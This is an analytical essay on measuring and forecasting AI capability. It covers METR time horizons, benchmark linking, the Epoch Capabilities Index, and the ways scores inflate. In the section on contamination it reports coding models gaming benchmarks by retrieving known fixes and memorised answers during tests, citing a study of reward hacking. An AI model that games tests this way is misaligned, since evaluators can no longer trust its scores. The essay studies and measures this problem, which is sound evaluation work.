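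The 80% horizon is a more extreme example. In a February 2026 reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. A model might have an 80% chance on a typical one-hour task and still do much worse on one-hour tasks overall, since the hard ones lower the average more than the easy ones raise it. METR staff replied that their method already allows for most of this variation, and Moss withdrew part of the criticism. The estimates still differ widely. For what was probably Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss's model gave about 110 minutes for tasks of typical difficulty and five minutes for a randomly chosen task. But in Moss's steady-growth forecast, using the random-task definition instead of the typical-task one moved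 the date for month-long tasks by only 20 months, from early 2029 to late 2030.

A level error can still be serious when a forecast starts from a single model. The interval for Opus 4.6 covers 3.6 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, the forecast reaches month-long tasks in July 2026 if it starts from the upper end of that interval and in November 2027 if it starts from the lower end. Starting from the fitted line instead of the latest point averages out some of the error in individual models' estimates, but not an error they all share.

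An error that grows with task length is harder to deal with, because it changes the slope. Suppose that METR times short tasks correctly but increasingly overestimates longer ones, so that a true horizon of h minutes shows up as h raised to some power γ greater than 1. Then

log(h^γ) = γ × a + γ × b × d

The measured slope is γ times the true one, and the measured doubling time is too short by the same factor.

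Kwa thinks this matters little for the long-run trend. The task lengths in the original study span a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. If METR had overestimated the longest tasks by a factor of two, there would have been 12 doublings in the same number of years, and the doubling time would be about 8% longer. But Kwa also reports a warning from Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR. Most of the long tasks have no measured human times, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could give a false picture of how much progress sped up in 2025.

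The same measurement error changes the estimated doubling time more over a shorter period. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour in February 2025, and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours a year later. That is 3.6 doublings, or one roughly every 100 days. If the later horizon was really six hours, there were 2.6 doublings, or one every 140 days. Over two more years, these two rates would produce growth that differs by a factor of about four. Errors in the longest tasks therefore have little effect on the long-run doubling time, but they have much more effect on the faster recent rate, which has given better forecasts for 2026.

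The penalty on steep curves was an error that exaggerated the trend, because it shortened weak models' horizons and lengthened strong ones'. The effect was small, since a 20% change is only a third of a doubling and there are nearly eight doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6. The January change of tasks had a larger effect. It lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

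Two other possible errors would bias the slope in opposite directions. If noise makes the longest tasks look longer than they are, as Barry suspects, recent growth has been slower than the chart shows. Barry's noise adjustment made little difference to 50% horizons before Opus 4.5 and a large difference after it. METR may also have given the hardest tasks to its strongest workers. A task that takes an average engineer 20 hours might then count as a 12-hour task, and recent growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't check this with the public data and has asked METR for more data.

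Critics have paid surprisingly little attention to the estimated task lengths. A statistician who works with METR made this point in a comment on Moss's post and expected the problem to get worse, since longer tasks are harder to time. Critics have argued more often about the success curve, which probably matters less for the growth rate. A commenter on the forum post *how to game the metr plot* pointed out that many different success curves still produce an exponential trend.

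Paying people to complete more of the long tasks would reduce uncertainty about the recent growth rate more than refining the statistics would, but it would be expensive. Kwa says the original team built and timed only as many tasks as they needed for a robust result, because both steps cost so much.

### Are equal steps on the chart equal gains?

A tenfold rise in the time horizon always takes up the same height on METR's logarithmic chart, but it may not always be the same improvement in ability. That depends on how much harder the longer tasks are for an AI.

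Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 using item response theory, a set of methods developed for exams that estimate the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions together. They analyzed 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks. Their main model gives each AI an ability α and each task a difficulty θ, and relates them to the probability of success, p, as follows:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × θ

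θ = f(log t) + e

Here t is the human time and β is the same for every AI. The function f converts human time into the average difficulty of tasks that long, and e is how much harder or easier a particular task, or its family, is than that average. METR's method assumes f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it bend, as long as difficulty never falls as tasks get longer.

The fitted f is close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, where a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a great deal. When a model's horizon rises from four minutes to 15, its chances of success on tasks of any given length therefore hardly change.

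The researchers also tested their curve on task families left out of the fit, where it predicted results better than METR's best straight-line version on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era, and for some of these the new horizon fell outside METR's 95% interval. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same success curves, so the flat stretch has little effect on current horizons.

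It hardly affects the trend either. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities α without converting them into hours. After they stretched and shifted the scale to match METR's, the abilities agreed almost perfectly with METR's horizons, and much better than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's straight-line method seems to smooth over the flat stretch, because each horizon depends on the model's results on every task. The chart may therefore be a good record of growing ability even where its labels in minutes are wrong.

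A more general problem with calling the growth in ability steady is that most benchmark scores have no natural unit. Going from 40% to 50% and from 80% to 90% are both gains of ten points, but how much a model has to improve for each depends on which tasks the benchmark's designers happened to include. Adding 50 easy problems would have raised every score without making any model better.

Estimating ability statistically solves only part of this problem. The scale for α has no fixed zero or unit, but shifting or stretching it doesn't change the predictions, and a straight trend line stays straight. Bending the scale can change the shape of the trend. For example, if we replace each ability with its exponential and adjust the success formula to match, the predictions stay exactly the same, but a steady rise now looks like an accelerating one. The test results alone can't determine which scale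 is right, so any claim that AI ability is growing steadily or speeding up depends partly on the choice of scale.

Measuring tasks by how long they take people is the best available reply to this objection. An hour of work means something outside the benchmark, and employers already plan and pay by the hour. The Lexile scale, which ties children's reading ability to the difficulty of texts, is a precedent. The Epoch Capabilities Index isn't tied to an outside measure like this, which lets it combine many benchmarks but makes a ten-point gain harder to interpret.

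Not every real-world unit would work. Kwa notes that when OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark built from paid freelance software jobs, the price of a task was unrelated to how often models succeeded. This is surprising because the price of a job ought to reflect the hours it takes, and Kwa doesn't know the reason.

Human time only partly works as a unit of measurement, because it depends on the person and the kind of work. METR says its two-hour tasks are best understood as what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, because someone who already knew the project would be faster. An AI's horizon also differs greatly between kinds of work. Doubling the horizon doesn't necessarily make an AI twice as useful. Kwa points out that an AI that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, which take people longer to sort out.

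The unit of task length is least certain for very long tasks, which most forecasts are about. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. Cotra suspects that many month-long software projects could partly be divided in the same way, into pieces of a few weeks or less. If so, difficulty may rise slowly beyond a certain length, and an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to manage much larger projects. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, since dividing up a six-month project well enough might take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring long tasks by how long a large team would need, instead of a single person.

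It is also unclear what a very long horizon would mean in practice. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon would need as much feedback from a manager as a person on a three-year project, or could do the job entirely on its own. METR's tasks don't settle this, because they are self-contained and involve no interaction with other people.

Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the roughly straight relationship between human time and difficulty to continue past the current limit of about 30 hours. It could flatten again, as it does between two and 30 minutes, or become steeper. The usual target, a month-long task of 167 hours, is more than five times that limit. With the same growth in ability, AI could reach month-long tasks sooner than the trend implies if the curve flattens past 30 hours, or later if it steepens.

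## Can scores from successive benchmarks be joined into one trend?

Scores from successive benchmarks can be joined into one trend if enough models have been tested on both the old benchmark and the new one. Those models' results show how scores on the two benchmarks correspond. Usually only a handful of models have been tested on both, and a small error in matching the scores can change the estimated growth rate as much as a real change in the pace of progress would.

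Forecasters have to join scores from different tests because no single test stays useful for long enough. The best model scored about 5% on FrontierMath Tier 4 when the tier appeared in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, as the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The second score is for a revised version of the tier, so the two scores don't cover quite the same problems. The revision can hardly explain a gain of more than 90 points, but it would matter when fitting a curve through the scores in between.

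Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that most recent benchmarks stay useful for one to two years. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, argues that the aging and repair of test questions should be treated as part of the measurement, citing a systematic study of saturation by Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026).

METR ran into the same limit. Most of the tasks it used to estimate its original time horizons took people eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) gives this as the reason it has to build much longer tasks. By March, Cotra was describing the revised task set as nearly saturated too.

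### What b = 1 means

Linking is the statistical work of placing scores from two tests on a common scale. The simplest method fits a straight line to the models that have taken both:

g(new) = a + b × g(old) + error

Here "old" and "new" are the same model's scores on the two tests, and g is the scale the analyst uses to compare them, such as a logarithmic scale for time horizons. The regression estimates a and b, and the error term covers whatever the line doesn't explain.

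If b = 1, changing tests moves every model's score by the same amount, a. For time horizons, that changes the level of the trend but not the doubling time. If b is greater than 1, the new test spreads the models' scores further apart and divides the doubling time by b. With b = 1.2, for example, a doubling time of six months becomes five, even though the models are the same.

The answer can depend on g, the transformation applied to the scores. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a later version with different questions and answer options. With raw percentages, the slope b was 1.31, which suggests that the new test spreads models out. With logarithms of the percentages, it was 1.98. But on the logit scale, log(p / (1 − p)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, b was 0.98, which is almost a pure shift. The logit is a natural choice for scores bounded by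 0% and 100%, but it isn't necessarily the only correct one. MMLU-Pro also requires more reasoning than MMLU, so the two tests may not measure the same ability.

### How new tasks changed METR's trend

METR's reported doubling time has fallen with each new set of tasks, from about seven months on the original set to about four on the January 2026 set and 3.6 in the November 2026 update. These drops don't by themselves show that AI progress has sped up twice, because METR changed the tasks as well as adding newer models, and the figures cover different years. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* nonetheless treated the January change as news about the pace of progress.

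For the January revision, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered another 53. Most of the tasks it removed or altered had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that a model could exploit. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR calculated doubling times on both sets:

| Models included | Original tasks | January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
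| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Over the full period, the new tasks made no difference to the doubling time. The fall from about seven months to about four comes partly from starting the trend line in 2023, which shortens the doubling time from 196 days to 165 even on the original tasks. Changing the tasks accounts for the rest of the fall, from 165 days to 131. The two sets of models mostly overlap but are not identical.

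METR measured some models on both sets of tasks, which allows a more direct check. The horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% on the new tasks, while Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 11% and GPT-5's by 55%. Costa fitted the linking equation to the logarithms of the horizons for seven of these models and found b = 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Leaving out one model at a time gave values of b between 1.13 and 1.28. Dividing the doubling time of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, so the change of tasks can account for most of the apparent speed-up since 2023. At the ends of Costa's interval, the doubling time would be 162 or 119 days.

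METR's January announcement also gives horizons on both sets for seven models. Fitting the same equation to those figures gives b = 1.26, which converts a doubling time of 165 days to 131 days, the figure METR reported. A match this close is partly luck, but it leaves little of the change to be explained by differences between the two groups of models.

METR also moved to new testing software in January, but this seems to have mattered much less. On the revised tasks, o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new, and the results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were just as close. Changing the tasks had a much larger effect on some models. With the new software, o3's horizon rose from 78 minutes on the original tasks to 119 on the revised ones, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's went from 59 to 57.

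METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them, but it considers the new set better overall. The 131-day figure is within the old 95% interval, but this is less reassuring than it seems, because that interval shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the January tasks were also in the original set.

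METR never re-measured GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which would have required substantial changes to the scaffold. Its long-run trend therefore joins their old horizons to the newer models' revised ones without any conversion. Converting the old horizons with the line fitted to METR's seven shared models would turn one minute into about 20 seconds and make the long-run trend steeper. That conversion is doubtful because none of the seven had an old horizon below five minutes, and all the added tasks came from HCAST, whose shortest tasks take about a minute. Those tasks could provide very little information about a model that only manages tasks of a few seconds.

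The two effects are harder to separate in the November update. Faisal's summary of the update gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is shorter than the 131 days METR had found for models since 2023 but longer than the 89 days for models since 2024, so whether the estimate rose or fell depends on which years the new figure covers.

The change in tasks could affect the estimated doubling time considerably. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on the January tasks, and GPT-6 Astra, released seven months later, had a horizon of about 40 hours on the November tasks. If the two scores are directly comparable, the doubling time is about four months. If Opus 4.6 would have scored 18 hours on the November tasks, the doubling time is about six months, and if it would have scored eight hours, it is about three months.

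The link between these two sets will also depend on a narrow range of models. METR regards horizons above 16 hours as unreliable on the January tasks, so the strongest models are poorly suited to a comparison. Weak models fail nearly all the long tasks, so their scores provide little information about how hard those tasks are. METR also doesn't measure every notable model in between. In May 2026 its results page listed no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. Fithian recommends checking horizons against diagnostic plots whenever longer tasks are added to a set, and Kinniment and colleagues included an appendix of time horizon diagnostics in the November post.

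### How Epoch AI joins dozens of benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index can join two benchmarks even if no model has taken both, as long as other benchmarks connect them. Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, developed the method. It estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty at the same time:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

In this equation, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is again the logistic function. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Each benchmark has its own slope α, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. The slope is low for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks.

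Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and model A scores 88% on the first and 12% on the second. Since σ(2) is 0.88 and σ(−2) is 0.12, A is two units above the first benchmark's difficulty and two below the second's. The second benchmark is therefore four units harder. If model B has been tested only on the second benchmark and scores 50%, it is two units more capable than A and should score about 98% on the first. With many models and benchmarks, the fitting procedure computes the set of numbers that best fits all the known scores.

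Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because those models help little in connecting the tests. The scores alone don't determine the zero or the unit of the scale, so the researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of everyday reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The published index uses the same method with the numbers rescaled.

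The main benefit of joining benchmarks is a much longer series than any one benchmark can provide. The most capable models follow a roughly straight line over time, rising by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). The fitting procedure does not force this result, since it doesn't use models' release dates or the computing power used to train them.

A straight line on this scale doesn't prove that ability is growing steadily, because the units depend on the assumed logistic curve and the choice of benchmarks. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a similar objection to every existing measure of AI capability.

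The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's abilities. This works fairly well on average, and the predictions accounted for 71% of the variation among benchmarks with more than 25 scores. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues cite another Epoch AI analysis that found a second dimension in the data, nicknamed "Claudiness", for models that are good at coding but weaker at vision and mathematics. A change in the overall index could therefore mislead a forecaster who cares mainly about software.

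Another weakness is that the method weights each benchmark's average score equally. If someone split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, its questions would count about twice as much, even though the results were identical. Fitting the model to individual questions, as item response theory normally does, would avoid this, but many benchmarks have no published question-level results. Some of the scores also come from outside sources that tested different models with different scaffolds.

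New benchmarks matter most for measuring recent progress, but they are the hardest to place on a common scale. When every model is far below a test's difficulty, large differences in difficulty barely affect the scores. With a slope of 1, a model's predicted score is 1.8% on a test four units above it and 0.2% on a test six units above it. A few lucky answers could hide that difference. Ho and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that the hardest benchmarks were still well beyond the best models, but suspected that these difficulty estimates were too high because few models had yet done well on the newest tests. GPT-6 Astra's result on FrontierMath Tier 4, one of the hard benchmarks in their comparison, is consistent with that suspicion, but unexpectedly fast progress could also explain it.

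The researchers converted the scale into METR's time horizons to make it easier to interpret. They fitted the conversion to about 60% of METR's models and tested it on the rest, where it accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Most single benchmarks did worse, with a median of 62% among the 18 that shared at least five models with METR's data. This agreement between two differently constructed scales is encouraging, but it covers horizons of a few hours at most.

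The forecast to October 2028 is far outside that range. Extending the line for three years gives a capability of about 4.4, which Ho and colleagues convert to a time horizon of 17 weeks (95% interval: 2.6 to 30 weeks). These seem to be weeks of clock time, because their conversion formula puts a capability of 4.4 at about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of 168 hours but 48 working weeks of 40 hours. The same ambiguity between working time and clock time shifted the date for month-long tasks in foxphilip's explainer.

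The researchers call their forecast naive. It ignores what causes the trend, so it would miss a slowdown in the growth of computing power or a speed-up from AI systems helping with AI research. They also backtested the method using data up to September 2024, a date they deliberately chose as a hard case. The extended line slightly underestimated the next year's progress, probably because it didn't account for the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that advanced the frontier after September 2024 was a reasoning model.

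So far the forecast looks a little low again. Starting from GPT-5 and adding 0.55 units a year gives a capability of about 3.25 for September 2026, or a horizon of about 27 hours by the same conversion. METR estimated about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The gap is about half a doubling, well within the uncertainty of both the conversion and METR's measurement.

### What an audit of the public data found

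Costa set out to forecast AI milestones but gave up on the planned analysis because the public data couldn't support it without strong extra assumptions. The resulting audit covers evidence published up to August 12, 2026 on 62 AI systems, of which 35 are open-weight (outsiders can download them) and 27 are closed. Costa recorded 144 events, such as model releases, test results, changes of method and corrections, and traced each quantitative result to its source.

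The first problem was that few systems had both a training compute estimate and a time horizon, and relating the two requires both figures for the same system. Costa had compute estimates for 43 systems and METR horizons for 26, but both for only seven. All 35 open-weight systems had a compute estimate, but none had a horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate, including all those from 2026.

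These gaps aren't random, because companies decide what to disclose and have disclosed less about recent closed models. Statistical methods for filling in missing values usually assume that the missing cases resemble the known ones, which would be a poor assumption here. Although a line through the seven complete cases looks smooth, they are too few and too close together in time to tell whether compute, better training methods or a change in testing produced the improvement.

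Including older data might make the overlap somewhat larger. Costa used horizons from METR's January 2026 tasks, but METR's log of updates shows that it also published horizons for open-weight models in 2025, including DeepSeek-V3, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking. Using those horizons would mean joining results from the old and new tasks, with the uncertainty already described.

The audit also found that 52 of the 71 substantive quantitative results (73%) came from METR's time horizon program, and only six came from peer-reviewed publications. Costa measured how concentrated the sources were by adding up the squares of their shares, which gave 0.542. The record contains 16 sources, but it is as concentrated as if it had 1.85 sources of equal size. If METR's choice of tasks or scoring favors some kinds of model, the same bias may affect all 52 results, and no comparable long-running program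 exists to check them against.

The figure of 52 probably exaggerates METR's share, however, because METR supplied both a 50% and an 80% horizon for each of 26 systems, and each pair comes from a single fitted curve. Counting each system once would leave 26 METR results out of 45, or 58%. That is still a majority. It also leaves the record with even fewer separate measurements than it appears to contain.

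The small number of shared models limits what we can learn from the links between benchmarks. Costa calculated that, for both the METR link and the MMLU link, b would have to differ from 1 by about 0.25 for a standard statistical test to detect the difference 80% of the time. A new set of tasks could therefore change the growth rate by 10% or 20%, and the change might well go unnoticed. Detecting a 10% departure would take about 31 shared models for METR's tasks and 23 for the MMLU pair, assuming the extra models were as noisy and as widely spread as the existing ones. METR re-measured only 14 models in total for its January revision. Choosing shared models that cover the whole range of scores could reduce the number needed.

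Costa's percentages describe a hand-picked sample, so they can't be used as estimates for the whole field. Costa chose systems that were necessary for the attempted analysis or historically important, and lists four known systems missing from the sample. A sample assembled to study time horizons will naturally contain many results from METR. The audit also covers only public evidence, and developers may have much fuller records of their own models.

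The link slope, b, comes from ordinary regression, which treats the old horizons as exact even though their error bars are wide. Random error in the old scores would normally make b look smaller than it is, so the new tasks may stretch the trend by more than 20%. But the two sets share many tasks, which makes their errors similar and the direction of the bias less certain. Costa recommends a method that allows for errors in both scores, if comparable error estimates are available.

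More shared models would help with most of these problems, but closed models don't stay available. Some that METR measured on its original tasks were withdrawn before it could test them on the new ones. Costa proposes, among other designs, a fixed panel of open-weight models that researchers retest whenever a benchmark changes. Anyone can keep a copy of such a model and run it years later. The panel would still need to include models strong enough to solve some of the newest tasks.

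## Can scores rise without a matching rise in ability?

Benchmark scores can rise faster than ability for at least four reasons. The answers may be in the models' training data, the tests may be faulty, developers may train models on similar tasks, and testers may allow more computing power. As with the errors in METR's human times, a distortion changes the slope of the trend line if it grows, but a constant one just moves the line up or down. For example, a distortion that adds nothing in 2024 and ten points in 2026 adds five points a year to the slope.

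### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Companies train models on enormous amounts of public text and code, and many benchmarks come from the same sources. A model that has memorized an answer can get the question right without being able to solve it.

SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed to contamination because its problems come from open-source Python projects whose fixes are public. OpenAI, which helped create the benchmark in 2024, announced in February 2026 that it would stop reporting scores on it, and gave contamination as one of two reasons (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*). OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems,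 and Gemini did so for one problem when given only its ID number.

OpenAI didn't estimate how many points this added. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) did so for 20 other benchmarks, using four base models, which are language models that haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, with the answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and copied a typo. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first place to last, while DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points.

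The 16.6-point drop probably overstates the effect of the leaks the researchers found, because ERNIE could surely have solved some of those problems anyway. But the method counts only word-for-word copies, so it misses answers that a model has partly memorized.

Later models have had more chances to see a benchmark's answers, while a model trained before the benchmark came out can't have seen them. If every model had seen the same share, contamination would mostly shift the trend line. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that apparent progress diverges from real progress when exposure grows over time, and that easy questions are the most likely to leak because they circulate most widely. Charts of record scores worsen the problem because the model with the most inflated score is more likely to hold the record. Among the four base models, a line through the record scores would have gone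 through ERNIE.

Models can also find answers during the test. Jain measured this at Cursor, which sells a coding tool, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. Jain ran models on SWE-bench Multilingual, which uses real bugs in several programming languages, first with the standard setup and then without the project's version history and with internet access limited to software packages.

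| Model and effort setting | Standard setup | Restricted setup | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |

For the Claude models, this distortion inflates the rate of improvement. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the standard score rose by 14.8 points and the restricted score by only 6.0, so about 60% of the apparent gain disappeared under the restrictions. The gap between the two scores did not grow this way for the GPT models. Some of the gap may reflect legitimate help that the models lost along with internet access.

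A model may look up an answer that it could have worked out itself. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, an automated auditor classified 63% of Opus 4.8's successful runs, or about 55% of all tasks, as having retrieved the known fix. The restricted setup lowered the score by only 14 points, from 87.1% to 73.0%, so the model could apparently solve most of those tasks by itself.

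There is also evidence that memorization explains little of some large gains. For its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic filtered out SWE-bench problems with signs of memorized solutions. According to *Section 6*, a summary of the card's chapter on capabilities, pass rates stayed stable however strict the filter was, and Mythos Preview kept its lead. However, Anthropic was checking its own model, and a filter that looks for copied code could miss cases where the model remembers only what the hidden tests require.

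### Defective test items

A faulty test can reject correct solutions or accept wrong ones. OpenAI's other reason for abandoning SWE-bench Verified was that some of its tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI's engineers reviewed 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the problems, was a test that demanded a particular way of writing the solution. In one case, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

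The 59.4% applies only to the problems in the audit, which OpenAI picked because a strong model struggled with them. That is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If those 82 are unsolvable, the highest possible score is about 84%, which is below the 87% and 88% that the trend formula and the median forecaster predicted for around the end of 2025. Progress did slow as scores approached that level, with the record rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's announcement.

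But Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026, so it must have solved at least about 50 of the 82. It may have inferred the missing requirements from each project's conventions or memorized them. OpenAI found signs of memorization in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning mentioned an option that the hidden tests required but that only a later version of the software included. Anthropic's filter suggests that memorization does not explain Mythos Preview's score, but nobody has settled the question.

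Tests that accept wrong solutions inflate scores. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stricter tests for half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and rejected about one in five of the solutions that had previously passed. The top score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the leading system dropped to fifth.

Even defects that never change can bend a trend. Suppose that a share q of the tasks reject every solution, a share r accept any solution, and a model solves a share p of the sound tasks. Then

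measured score = r + (1 − q − r) × p

With q = 10% and r = 5%, a model that solves 20% of the sound tasks scores 22%, and one that solves 90% scores 81.5%, so a real gain of 70 points appears as 59.5. The distortion changes from +2 points to −8.5 because the stronger model loses more to unfair tests and gains less from lax ones. In this simple calculation, all defects shrink the measured gain, but real lax tests may increase it because they tend to accept plausible, incomplete fixes, which stronger models may be better at writing.

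Repairing the defects can then make scores jump suddenly. In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. By the time of its next audit, frontier scores on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were also broken, and withdrew the recommendation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) dates the withdrawal to July.

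*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks and discarded 89. The repairs changed instructions or grading files but almost never the hidden tests. For each task with revised instructions, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original had to solve it from the new text alone. Claude Opus 5 then solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks. Of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 had gone unsolved by every system tested on the old version. After the repairs, all the frontier systems solved 15. A chart that joined the old and new scores without adjustment would make these corrections look like progress in ability.

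### Training aimed at the kind of task tested

A developer can also raise a score by training a model on many tasks that resemble the test, without using any of the test questions. The model does get better at that kind of task, but the score becomes misleading when people take it as a sign of broader ability.

Automatically graded benchmarks are the easiest to target because they have both things reinforcement learning needs, a large supply of tasks and a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. In the January 2026 note for METR, Kwa pointed out that anything a computer can grade can also serve as a training environment. To avoid overstating real performance, benchmark designers therefore have to make their tasks more realistic than the companies' own training tasks, which Kwa considers hard.

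The forum post *how to game the metr plot* applied this worry to time horizons. During 2025, the best models' horizons were between one and four hours, and METR's original set had only 14 tasks of that length. Most were cybersecurity contests or machine learning problems. The HCAST paper describes their topics publicly, so a company could generate similar tasks to train on or buy them from a data vendor. The post argued that companies were already training hard on these subjects for commercial reasons, which would have the same effect even if no company was targeting METR's chart.

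A rough calculation suggests that one or two more passes would raise a model's horizon modestly, rather than significantly as the post suggested. The fourteen tasks between one and four hours long cover two doublings of task length, so there are seven tasks per doubling. If the steepness of the success curve stays fixed, each extra task that a model reliably passes raises its horizon by about a seventh of a doubling, or 10%. Two extra tasks raise it by about 22%, well within METR's error bars, and doubling it would take about seven. METR's weighting of similar tasks and the uneven spacing of task lengths would change these figures somewhat.

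The replies addressed the post's criticism of the success curve better than its point about training. The post's author came to accept that the curve's shape hardly matters for the trend, but still considered the match between METR's topics and the companies' priorities a serious problem. A researcher who worked on the METR study disagreed with parts of the post but considered the limited number and range of tasks among the main reasons for caution.

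Another commenter argued that six years of data and similar trends on other benchmarks support exponential growth, despite the flaws in those 14 tasks. Someone replied that the industry has changed so much that the recent trend matters more, and that this recent trend depends on very few tasks. Both points seem right, because targeted training can hardly explain the whole rise since GPT-2 but could explain some of the faster growth since 2024, when companies were expanding reinforcement learning.

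*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* measures how much performance depends on the tasks being familiar. It repeats an earlier experiment with 89 coding tasks whose requirements or starting code had been slightly changed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changes may also have made the tasks harder, so these drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points can't be attributed entirely to targeted training.

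Targeted training shifts the trend line up if it gives every generation of models the same boost, and makes the line steeper if developers put more effort into it each year. The two drops can't show which is happening, because there is no comparable result for older models.

### Larger computing budgets

A model can try more approaches and correct more mistakes when testers let it use more tokens, the fragments of words that it reads and writes.

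In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with different token budgets. On FrontierMath, raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens added 11.7 points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, raising it from 64,000 to five million added 11.9 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, raising it from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points, perhaps because the usual budget was already large.

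The gains varied a lot between models. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so 11.7 points is between one and two problems. The researchers also let models submit answers repeatedly and counted a problem as solved if any answer was correct. In half of the runs, they told the model whether each answer was right. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Someone using a model on a new problem usually has no such feedback.

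The trend line in benchmark scores becomes steeper if testers give each new generation of models a bigger budget than the last, even if the models themselves don't improve. Raising every model's budget by the same factor moves the whole line up without changing its slope, provided every model gains equally.

Keeping a small budget fixed can cause the opposite error, making progress look slower than it is. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving fairly early as their budgets grew, while the later models generally kept improving. A small budget therefore hides more of what the newer models can do. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving harder problems and solving them more reliably, and less consistently by using fewer tokens.

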